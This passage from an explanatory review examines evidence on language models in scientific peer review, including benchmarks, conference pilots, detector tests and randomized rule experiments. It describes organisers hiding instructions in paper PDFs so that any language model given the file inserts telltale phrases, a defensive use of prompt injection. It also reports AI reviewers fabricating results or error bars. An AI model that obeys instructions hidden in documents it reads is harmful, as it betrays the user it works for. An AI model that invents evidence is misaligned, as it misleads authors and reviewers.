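| Makes harsh, unrealistic or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Reports something as missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
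| Repeats what the other AI reviewers wrote | 28 |
| Is vague or wordy, with no clear request | 24 |

In the first type, the facts are usually right but the severity is wrong. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this comment agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN collaborations keep such details internally and nobody expects a paper to include them. The objection is reasonable by general standards of open science, so the mistake is hard to notice for anyone outside the field, including an editor.

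A rarer mistake, found in nine comments, was to cite evidence that appeared only after the manuscript was posted. A cut-off date on the literature search, as in AppliedScientist, should prevent most of these.

Another 132 comments described strengths. The most common strength, mentioned in 45, was careful checking of statistics and methods, such as noticing that an analysis treated related measurements as independent. The next, mentioned in 28, was checking the submitted code. In a paper on using neural networks to compute the behaviour of electrons, GPT-5.2 found that the main text and the algorithm were inconsistent about a central formula, and that the code allowed two versions. Readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run, and no other reviewer had checked. The scientist who rated this item was impressed and admitted not checking code regularly, because it takes too long.

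The comments came from scientists who chose to write them, so the counts show which problems people noticed and not how often each occurred.

### Scoring newer models automatically

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be impractical, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, in which a language model does the rating on 78 of the papers. Precision is the share of a reviewer's items that the AI judge rates fully positive. Recall is the share of good human criticisms, meaning those that both scientists rated fully positive, that the reviewer also raises. The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*, is low if either is low. The last column of this table gives the share of fully positive items in the original study, where scientists did the rating.

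| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully positive, rated by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 | – |

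The newer version of each model did no better overall than the one before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse because it raised few of the human criticisms. Kim and colleagues conclude from the scores that the models have a lot of room for improvement. But a model can't be expected to raise close to 100% of the human criticisms, since one human reviewer raised only about a quarter of another's points.

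The precision figures look too high. The AI judge rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's items fully positive, while the scientists had rated 60.0% of its items that way on nearly the same papers. The benchmark's reviews came from a slightly later version of the agent software, but that is unlikely to explain a 29-point gap. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the two figures are almost the same, so the judge doesn't overrate all models equally, which could change their order.

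Kim and colleagues justify the AI judge by its agreement with the scientists. On correctness, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists 87.9% of the time, while two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But the scientists accepted about 89% of those items as correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with them about as often.

Kim and colleagues also used the benchmark to compare public reviewing services, including their own, CMU Paper Reviewer. With GPT-5.4 and up to 15 items per paper, it reached an F1 score of 58.6, ahead of the Stanford Agentic Reviewer at 51.7 and OpenAIReview at 47.9. However, Kim and colleagues also designed the criteria and the benchmark, and they built their reviewer on the script from their own study, which already asked for items in the form that the criteria reward. The lead also depends on the settings, since CMU Paper Reviewer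 scored 50.5, slightly below Stanford's service, with Claude Opus 4.7 and a limit of five items. Stanford's reviewer found more of the good human criticisms (45.4%) than any version of CMU Paper Reviewer did. Its F1 score was below the leading 58.6 because its precision was lower, and precision is the measure that depends most on the AI judge.

### Medical papers and computer architecture

Two smaller studies cover other fields. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues compared five language models' reviews of several submissions to the medical journal *The BMJ* with two human reviews of each submission. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each got the manuscript and a single prompt. An experienced editor scored all the reviews with the Review Quality Instrument, a questionnaire of eight items rated from 1 to 5.

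The preliminary results cover 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews. On average, the AI reviews scored higher for identifying strengths and weaknesses (4.12 against 2.70), for constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00), and for useful comments on the writing, organisation, tables and figures (3.72 against 1.80), where the gap was largest. None of these three items measures whether the criticisms are correct.

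These reviews cover only five submissions, and one editor rated all the reviews. Reviews of the same paper aren't independent of one another, so the very small p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Alahdab and colleagues plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals and have a second editor rate the reviews as well.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* that overall scores alone can make AI reviews look better than they are. They evaluated several hundred human and AI reviews of papers from ICLR 2026 and *Nature Communications* using several measures, including a language model's ratings and overlap with human reviewers' concerns.

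Wu tested a panel of AI reviewers, running on Claude Opus 4.7, on 20 computer architecture papers. All 20 were his own group's submissions, because reviews in that field are confidential and he had no access to reviews of other groups' papers. The panel found 85% of the human reviewers' concerns overall. It raised 139 of the 145 concerns that the humans treated as major (96%), 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones.

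The 85% isn't comparable with GPT-4's hit rate of about 31%, because Wu counted the share of human concerns that the AI also raised, while Liang and colleagues mostly counted the share of AI comments that matched a human's. Wu's panel also had far more chances to match, since it made about 94 comments per paper against about 34 human concerns. Wu accepted partial matches, where the AI comment takes a related angle on the same issue. The typical match scored 0.65 for similarity, which is Wu's threshold between a partial match and a paraphrase, so about half of the matched concerns were only partial matches. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments and judged the matches.

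Wu counts the panel's 29 unmatched comments per paper as false alarms because he treats the human reviews as the ground truth. He notes that some may be valid concerns that no reviewer wrote down. This is plausible, since 82% of the AI criticisms that no human had raised were correct in the ratings by Kim and colleagues. But those AI reviewers kept only their most serious criticisms, while Wu's panel wrote dozens, so the panel's unmatched comments are probably weaker on average.

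The panel was also harsher than the human reviewers. When they disagreed on how serious a shared concern was, the panel rated it more serious in 233 cases and less serious in 99. Its average recommendation was negative for 19 of the 20 papers, including all but one of those that conferences accepted. The accepted papers still ranked higher on average than the rejected ones, so an author can use the recommendation to compare drafts, but a negative one doesn't mean much in itself.

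### Specific comments that may not be true

In 2023, researchers complained most about vague feedback. Vats and colleagues found that systems no longer differ much in how vague their reviews are. They asked people what separates good reviews from poor ones, repeating the exercise until the answers settled on five criteria, and then had an AI judge apply these to reviews by several systems. Every system scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on comprehension (whether the review identifies the paper's main contributions) and substance (whether it makes specific and non-trivial technical criticisms), so Vats and colleagues left both out of the final score. The systems still differed on overlap, faithfulness and calibration, which do count towards it.

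Four human experts agreed closely with the judge's ratings on 100 papers (Spearman correlation 0.84), but they checked only the three criteria on which the systems' scores still differed. The judge may simply score too high on the other two, where the scores were near-perfect. Another AI judge, which compared reviews in pairs, found large differences in accuracy. It rated the reviewer built by Vats and colleagues more accurate than each of four small fine-tuned models in more than 90% of comparisons. That reviewer won 48.5% of accuracy comparisons with Stanford's reviewer and lost 24.8%, and the two were about level on constructive value.

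A review can therefore name the right table, quote a number and propose a sensible experiment while being wrong about what the table contains. Only some of these errors lower the faithfulness mark, because it falls only when the paper contradicts a claim. Claims that the paper neither confirms nor contradicts are not penalized, since the conversion to text might have lost a table containing the missing detail. An AI reviewer that invented a result the paper never mentions would therefore keep its full mark.

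## What do authors do with AI feedback?

Even a correct criticism improves a paper only if the authors act on it. This is hard to measure, because authors who revise after reading an AI review might have revised anyway. The best test is to send feedback to randomly chosen authors and compare them with authors who got none.

### A randomized experiment on arXiv

Researchers ran this test in 2024 on arXiv, where authors can replace a preprint with a new version at any time. They collected preprints posted between January and June that still had only one version, and analysed 31,020 of them from 150 fields. Within each field, they randomly assigned preprints to a treatment or control group. A system built on a language model wrote feedback on each preprint in the treatment group, and the researchers emailed every author a private link to it. They did not contact authors in the control group.

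Over the next month, authors in the treatment group posted 0.044 revisions per preprint, against 0.039 in the control group. This is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only about five extra revisions for every 1,000 preprints that received feedback. Nearly all authors in both groups posted no revisions.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the two groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.002, and the true effect could be anything from almost zero to about 0.009 revisions per preprint. The treatment group also includes authors who never opened the link, which lowers the average effect. If one team in four read the feedback and the email didn't affect the others, the effect on teams that read it would be four times as large, or 0.02.

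The feedback had the clearest effect on authors who were outside the mainly English-speaking research regions, were early in their careers, or had a low h-index (a measure based on how many papers a researcher has published and how often others cite them). The effect was also clear for preprints with weaker links to the existing literature. For the opposite groups, such as senior authors, the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. They suggest that AI feedback helps most where people have little access to criticism from colleagues. This is plausible, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. If they do differ, the reason may be that senior researchers are more likely to delete unsolicited email.

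The email also seems to have changed how people wrote later papers. The researchers estimated how much of each author's text a language model had written or altered. Among authors who had used little or no AI before the experiment, those who were sent feedback used AI more over the following year than the control group did.

The design's main weakness is that it has no placebo. The control group received no email, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of being contacted. Any message about a preprint might remind its authors of a mistake they had meant to fix, and a message offering AI feedback also advertises AI tools. A placebo group could have received generic writing advice, or feedback on somebody else's paper. The researchers used one fixed procedure for all the feedback, so the results don't depend on how skilfully each author could prompt a model.

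The researchers also explored which kinds of changes authors made. Authors who were sent feedback made more changes related to ethics and novelty, which suggests they did more than copy-edit. But the researchers call this increase only "directional", meaning it is in the expected direction but could be due to chance. With revision rates this low, each group probably had only 600 or 700 revisions.

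The main outcome is therefore the number of revisions, whatever they contain. In the invented image classifier example, Reply A (softer wording), Reply B (a fabricated error bar) and Reply C (five real repeats) would each count as one revision. The experiment is good evidence that an emailed AI review makes a few more authors update their papers, but it can't show that the updated papers are more correct.

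### One AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The AAAI-26 conference gave an AI review to every paper that reached full review, so there was no control group. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), who ran the pilot, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each of the 22,977 papers also got at least two human reviews. The AI review was labelled as such and gave no score or recommendation to accept or reject. Papers that passed the first phase got further human reviews, and their authors could reply to all the reviews, including the AI review.

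The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 in stages, with separate prompts for the model to examine the paper's story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code in the evaluation and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. The model then drafted a review, checked it against the paper and wrote a final version. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, paid for with credits donated by OpenAI.

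Biswas and colleagues tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43% of them, and the full system found 64%. The significance stage found 53% of the errors of its own type, but only 45% of that type appeared in the final review, so some correct criticisms were lost when the model combined its notes. Invented references were rare. In a sample of 100 reviews with 1,356 citations, the only faulty citation named the wrong venue for a real paper.

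Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to fill in a questionnaire about each human and AI review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average difference between AI and human reviews. Negative values mean the AI reviews did worse.

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
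| Raises points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to the research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Avoids wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoids making technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Avoids overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. However, only 34.4% of authors agreed that the AI had raised important points the human reviewers had left out, while 37.6% disagreed. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

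Only 575 of the 5,834 responses came from authors rating an AI review, so these ratings cover at most one paper in 40. The respondents were volunteers, which Biswas and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results.

The comparison with human reviews has other problems. Everyone knew which review came from the AI, so their opinions about AI could affect their ratings. Human reviewers also scored the papers and the AI did not, so authors had more reason to resent the human reviews. Goldberg and colleagues measured this bias at NeurIPS. Biswas and colleagues found that authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, but thoroughness is only one of the criteria.

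The overall averages also combine ratings from authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members towards reviews in general, this difference makes the human reviews look worse than they are. When Biswas and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the AI reviews did better among authors than among committee members.

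In 320 written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. People also complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues, were too long, misread parts of the paper and lacked knowledge of the particular field. One author, who liked the review overall, wrote that it leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". These complaints resemble those scientists made about newer models in the study by Kim and colleagues. A long list of minor objections is especially a problem for authors, who have limited time to revise and can miss a real flaw in the list.

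Biswas and colleagues did not report what authors changed in response to the AI reviews. AAAI is continuing the pilot at its 2027 conference, where assigned reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own.

### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google has instead offered feedback to authors before they submit. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. One agent divides the paper into segments, such as the theory or the experiments, and gives more computing time to the harder ones. Other agents check each segment with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

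The simpler alternative is to run one model many times and collect everything it finds, but Jayaram and colleagues explain that this burdens authors. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, an author would have to check about 100 items from ten runs to find one critical error.

Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and the tool running on the same model found 26 (89.7%). They conclude that the papers' authors would have caught nearly all the errors if they had used the tool. But they don't report how many false alarms it raised, and an author who has dismissed several false alarms might dismiss a real error too.

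The two pilots used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The first was in November 2025 for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where papers consist mostly of mathematical proofs. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for more than 80% of submitted papers by the time the experiment ended. The second was in January 2026 for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and covered about 4,500 papers. For ICML, Google extended the tool to criticise experiments as well as proofs. In both pilots, only the authors saw the feedback, and they had time to revise before the deadline.

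Authors who answered Google's surveys afterwards reported the following:

| Response | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Said it made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found theory gaps that took more than an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
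| Ran new experiments | – | 31% |

The last two ICML figures apply only to authors whose papers contained theory and experiments respectively.

The most common complaints were that the tool got dates wrong or didn't know about recent work, misread PDFs, and called correct proofs wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have fixed the first two problems but are still working on the third. NeurIPS (2026) reports that Google also added parts of another reviewing system, ScholarPeer, after considering the problems ICML authors described.

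Google later offered the tool to authors submitting to NeurIPS 2026 and ICLR 2027. In the ICLR announcement, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues warn that the tool may flag correct statements as errors and miss real errors, and that authors must check the feedback themselves.

### How satisfied volunteers can mislead

The helpfulness figure of about 90% is uncertain, because an earlier report on the ICML pilot gives a lower one. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, counted 869 responses and reported that 73.3% of authors found the feedback very or mostly helpful. That is 637 people, while the later report's 90.7% of 733 responses is 665, so leaving out some of the responses can't explain the rise. Either the two reports counted different answers as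 helpful or one of them is wrong. The other figures that appear in both are nearly identical.

Cohen-Addad and Woodruff reported that 97% of the STOC authors who let Google publish their answers found the feedback helpful. Authors who liked the tool were probably more willing to let Google do so.

Even an accurate percentage describes only the people who replied. ICML received about 24,400 submissions, and authors used the tool on fewer than a fifth of them. Those authors were probably more open to AI than the rest, a reservation that Liang and colleagues also had about the volunteers in their GPT-4 survey. Only about a fifth of the users answered the questions. If 92.1% of the 869 respondents would use the tool again, that is 800 people. If each of the roughly 3,600 other papers on which the tool was used had one author who didn't reply, and half of those authors would use it again, the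 overall figure would be about 58%. The survey is compatible with a wide range of figures.

Authors may also be satisfied with feedback that is often wrong. More than 40% of the STOC respondents did not think the feedback was mostly grounded in fact, yet 97% wanted to use the tool again. This is rational, since ignoring three false alarms takes little effort if the fourth comment finds a serious error. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that the STOC authors, as experts, could readily tell the useful comments from the false ones, but they don't report checking whether authors rejected correct comments or accepted wrong ones. A student writing a first paper would find it harder to tell the difference. Wu similarly objects that these pilots rely on subjective ratings.

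### Why a repaired proof is better evidence

Authors' reports of gaps in their theory are better evidence that the tool improved papers than their calling its feedback helpful. An author can call feedback helpful because it was polite, fast and free, but a gap in a proof is a specific fault that the author can check line by line without trusting the tool. Authors also have little to gain by admitting that their proof was wrong, and in these cases they spent over an hour repairing it.

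Some of the repairs were substantial. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote that the tool had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm", which he fixed in time. Another author had missed an "embarrassingly simple bug" for months and had to change and add seven or eight pages of technical material to fix it. If the repairs were sound, these papers became more correct.

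Proofs are well suited to manuscript-only review because, unlike with an accuracy figure, all the evidence is on the page.

The evidence is limited because the authors reported the gaps themselves and nobody else checked them. Without a control group, it is also unclear how many of the errors a co-author or referee would have found later. But Jayaram and colleagues point out that STOC referees rarely check whole proofs, so referees would probably have missed many of the errors. The one-hour threshold also covers faults of very different severity. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University described an error that was "easily fixable" but took him two hours to write down.

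The gap between STOC's 11.6% and ICML's 35.4% is also hard to interpret. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers are less mathematically rigorous because ICML isn't a theory conference. That is likely, but Google had also changed the tool between the pilots, and the STOC figure comes from only about 14 authors. Neither percentage can be applied to all submissions, because authors whose serious errors the tool had caught may have been keener to answer the survey. This bias matters less if the question is only whether the tool ever finds serious errors that authors have missed, because a few confirmed cases are enough to answer that.

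The new experiments at ICML are evidence of what authors did with the feedback, in addition to what they thought of the tool. Running an experiment just before a deadline takes effort, so the 31% who did so must have taken the suggestions seriously. But the reports don't include the results of these experiments. Some authors may have found that their method worked less well than they had thought, as in Reply C, and it isn't known whether they then changed their claims or left the new results out.

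## What changes when AI coaches the human reviewer or writes the review?

Language models also work on the reviewer's side. They can comment on a review that a person has written, or write the review that the person then submits. The organisers of ICLR 2025 tested the first use in a randomized experiment, which Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*

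### The Review Feedback Agent

The system, called the Review Feedback Agent, checked reviews for three faults: vague comments, such as calling a paper "not novel" without naming the earlier work it resembles; misreadings, such as asking for a result the paper already contains; and unprofessional language, such as an attack on the authors' competence. The agent was not meant to add its own criticisms, and its instructions described most comments as already clear enough to leave alone.

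Five copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, worked in sequence. Two "actors" separately read the paper and the review, without the reviewer's scores, and listed faulty comments in the review with a suggestion for each. An aggregator merged the lists. A critic checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the paper, corrected or removed wrong suggestions, and cut nitpicks. A formatter then paired each comment with its suggestion.

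The feedback had to pass four automated tests, which also used language models. It could not just praise the reviewer or repeat the reviewer's point, and it had to address the reviewer, not the authors, and be in the right format. If it failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing. All four tests concerned the form of the feedback, and only the critic checked whether it was right about the paper.

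Before reviewing began, the organisers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of each paper's reviews would be selected for feedback. About an hour after a reviewer posted a selected review, the agent replied with suggestions. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer could ignore them.

The often-quoted figure of more than 20,000 reviews refers to the 22,467 that the organisers selected. Of these, 18,946 received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 others, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests. The control group had 22,364 reviews.

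### What the reviewers changed

Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the agent's effect, because it omits the selected reviews that needed no feedback but keeps similar ones in the control group. If nobody updated the omitted reviews, the update rate among all selected reviews was 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 percentage points.

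Thakkar and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to count the suggestions that reviewers adopted, and got 12,222, about one in six of those sent. The model agreed with human labels on 92% of 222 test cases. Reviewers adopted suggestions in quite different ways. One reviewer asked only how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Another reviewer complained that a paper on images covered only classification. The agent offered two sample questions about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word.

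| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of the review | 7 words | 21 words |
| Average length of the authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who edited a score before the rebuttal | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who edited a score during the rebuttal | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

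Reviewers in the feedback group edited their scores slightly more often, but neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. With three equal groups of papers, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in acceptance rates runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so a small increase is possible.

Two AI researchers also compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post by Zou and Thakkar on the conference's blog, reports this as an improvement in 89% of cases. But the 100 reviews came only from reviewers who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing. Updated reviews also grew by 80 words on average, and Goldberg and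 colleagues had found that padding alone raises a review's rating, so the researchers may have preferred the new versions partly for their length.

### Better wording or better papers?

Most of these results concern the wording of reviews. The agent mainly asked reviewers to be more specific about objections they already had, and nearly half of its suggestions asked them to clarify a concern about methods. A clearer objection could still lead to a better paper, because authors who know which baseline is missing can run it. The longer rebuttals are consistent with this, but authors could also have answered more questions without changing the paper. Thakkar and colleagues did not compare the revised papers.

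Correcting a reviewer's misreading can affect whether a paper is accepted more directly, since it can remove a false reason for rejection. But the agent rarely did this, because its instructions required it to be certain of the error and to quote the passage that proved it.

Reviewers' own accounts also suggest that the changes were mostly to wording. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of the ICLR reviewers and interviewed nine for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* Of the 19 who described their edits, nine added explanations or examples and six made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit, and several people who changed nothing found the suggestions redundant. The sample is small and overrepresents reviewers who updated a review (57%, about twice the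 rate in the full experiment).

### Reviews written by AI at ICLR 2026

A year later, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026. The conference allowed reviewers to use AI to polish their text but not to generate its content.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared about 9,000 of these reviews with 9,000 that Pangram's detector had classed as human-written. They used only papers that had received one of each, so differences between papers can't explain the results. GPT-4o listed categories of strengths and weaknesses and marked which ones each review mentioned.

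AI-written reviews commented less on presentation than human reviews did. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. About 17% of human reviews named clarity as a strength, and AI-written reviews did so roughly a third less often. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability (whether a method still works on larger problems).

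This doesn't show that polished prose has less influence on AI-written reviews, because good writing can raise a score without being mentioned. The attention to reproducibility also doesn't mean that these reviews tested whether results could be reproduced, since a reviewer can ask for missing settings or code after reading only the manuscript.

AI-written reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. By these averages the gap is 0.3 points, or about 7%, though the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. Part of the gap may arise because reviewers who let a model write for them have less time or expertise, or are more lenient, than those who don't. Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't remove this difference between reviewers.

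### What AI-text detectors can and cannot show

The comparison depends on Pangram sorting the reviews correctly. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and four other detectors on 50,156 reviews. They started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without a modern language model. They had several models write new reviews of the same papers, expand a human reviewer's main points into a full review, or polish a human review without changing its content.

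| Type of review | Pangram's label "AI" |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0% |
| Written by a model from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |
| Expanded by a model from a person's main points | 92.6% |
| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% |

The table gives the results for the harder part of the test, with newer models and more varied prompts. Pangram is very good at detecting whether a model wrote the sentences, but it can't identify who formed the opinions. It gives the same label to a review that a model invented and to one in which a model expanded a person's 163 words of notes to 679 words. Saha and colleagues therefore think that the 21% estimate for ICLR 2026 includes reviews with a real human contribution.

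Even polishing can change what a review says. When the prompt included the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve the content, the model sometimes added its own criticisms. Pangram classed around 20% of these loosely polished reviews as AI-written, and about three quarters of the carefully polished ones as human-written. The human and AI groups in the comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues therefore both include polished reviews, which probably makes the difference between purely human and purely AI-written reviews look smaller than it is.

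An error rate acceptable for estimating a percentage can be far too high for punishing individuals. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If reviewers had polished all of them with AI, as many conferences allow, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce rules that allow polishing but nothing more. Free detectors do worse, and the best of the three that Saha and colleagues tested caught only about 70% of the reviews written entirely by newer models.

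### Two rules for reviewers at ICML 2026

Comparing reviews after the fact can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of who chooses to use it. ICML 2026 came closer by randomly assigning some reviewers and papers to different rules on using language models. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that had scientists rate AI criticisms, report the results in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. The conservative rule banned language models entirely. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their text, but not to judge the paper, find its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

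Authors could insist on the ban, and those of 29% of papers did. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either rule, the organisers randomly moved a tenth to the ban:

| Average outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
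| Quality of review (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Only the differences in length and quality are clearly larger than chance would produce. Area chairs, the researchers who supervise the reviewing of each paper, rated the quality. Adjusting for length cut the quality gap from 0.08 to 0.04, which suggests that the area chairs were partly rewarding longer reviews. Kim, Deng and colleagues warn that AI-assisted reviews may also look better without being more accurate or useful.

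The organisers also randomized 1,920 reviewers who were willing to work under either rule, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. Those allowed to use AI wrote 199 more characters on average, but their scores, their confidence and the rated quality of their reviews were practically the same. However, in an anonymous survey in July 2026, after the reviewing had ended, 76% of reviewers who used AI said that it had improved their reviews.

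Many reviewers broke the rules. In the same survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using one in a way it prohibited. One respondent said the model had sometimes influenced their final judgment. The organisers had tried to catch violations by hiding instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban for any language model given the file to include two unusual phrases in its output. This method has almost no risk of false accusations, but it flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers it caught.

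Because some reviewers broke the rules, the experiment measures the effect of a rule and not the effect of using AI. Pangram classed 48.2% of sampled reviews by randomized reviewers under the ban as human-written, and 35.4% of those under the permissive rule. The rule therefore changed how only about one review in eight was written, which would dilute any effect of AI on scores about eightfold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores on the 940 papers runs from −0.067 to +0.071. If the rules affected scores only through AI use, the effect on a review that the rule changed could be as large as half a point in either direction on the six-point scale.

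That does not rule out the effects found in earlier, non-randomized studies. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reports that at ICLR 2025, among papers that a detector classed as AI-assisted, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.62 points higher than other reviews did. Only 517 reviews fell into this group, and nobody had assigned the reviewers to use AI, so lenient reviewers may have been more likely to use it. If the pattern holds, it could matter more for authors who revise with AI.

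## What happens when AI takes part in the exchange between reviewer and author?

At most conferences, authors can respond to reviews. A language model can write the response for them, and an AI reviewer can read it and change its score.

### What a good rebuttal does

To answer an objection, an author has to understand it, find the relevant evidence, and then concede or refute it. Authors should promise only work they can finish. Khatri and Patwardhan (2026), in *Defend*, consider refutation, factual accuracy and consistency the most important qualities of a rebuttal, because a reviewer's mistake can lower the score if nobody corrects it. A reply that thanks the reviewer and agrees to everything leaves such mistakes uncorrected.

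Ruan and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Author-in-the-Loop Response Generation and Evaluation* that often only the authors have the information a reply needs, such as the reason for a design choice or the result of a new experiment. They also cite earlier studies in which successful rebuttals were specific, stating exactly where a change was made or giving a number. A language model can imitate this specificity without having the information. In the image classifier example, a model working from the manuscript could promise to repeat the runs or invent an error bar, but it couldn't report how much the accuracy varied.

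### Turning the exchange into data

Two datasets present peer review as a multi-turn conversation. ReviewMT (2024) covers about 27,000 papers and 92,000 reviews, and a model trained on it can play the reviewer, the author or the decision maker. Wu and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on ReviewMT matched human reviews and decisions much more often than models that were only prompted. Re² (2025) has nearly 20,000 submissions with about 54,000 rebuttals, and matches reviews with the version of the paper that the reviewers read.

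AgentReview (2024) is a simulator in which language models play all the roles, in five stages:

1. Three reviewers assess the paper independently.
2. The author replies to the reviews.
3. The reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair and can update their reviews.
4. The area chair writes a meta-review, which summarises the reviews and the discussion.
5. The area chair accepts or rejects the paper.

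Researchers can change one thing, such as a reviewer's bias, and run the whole process again. LLM-REVal reuses this simulator to study revision.

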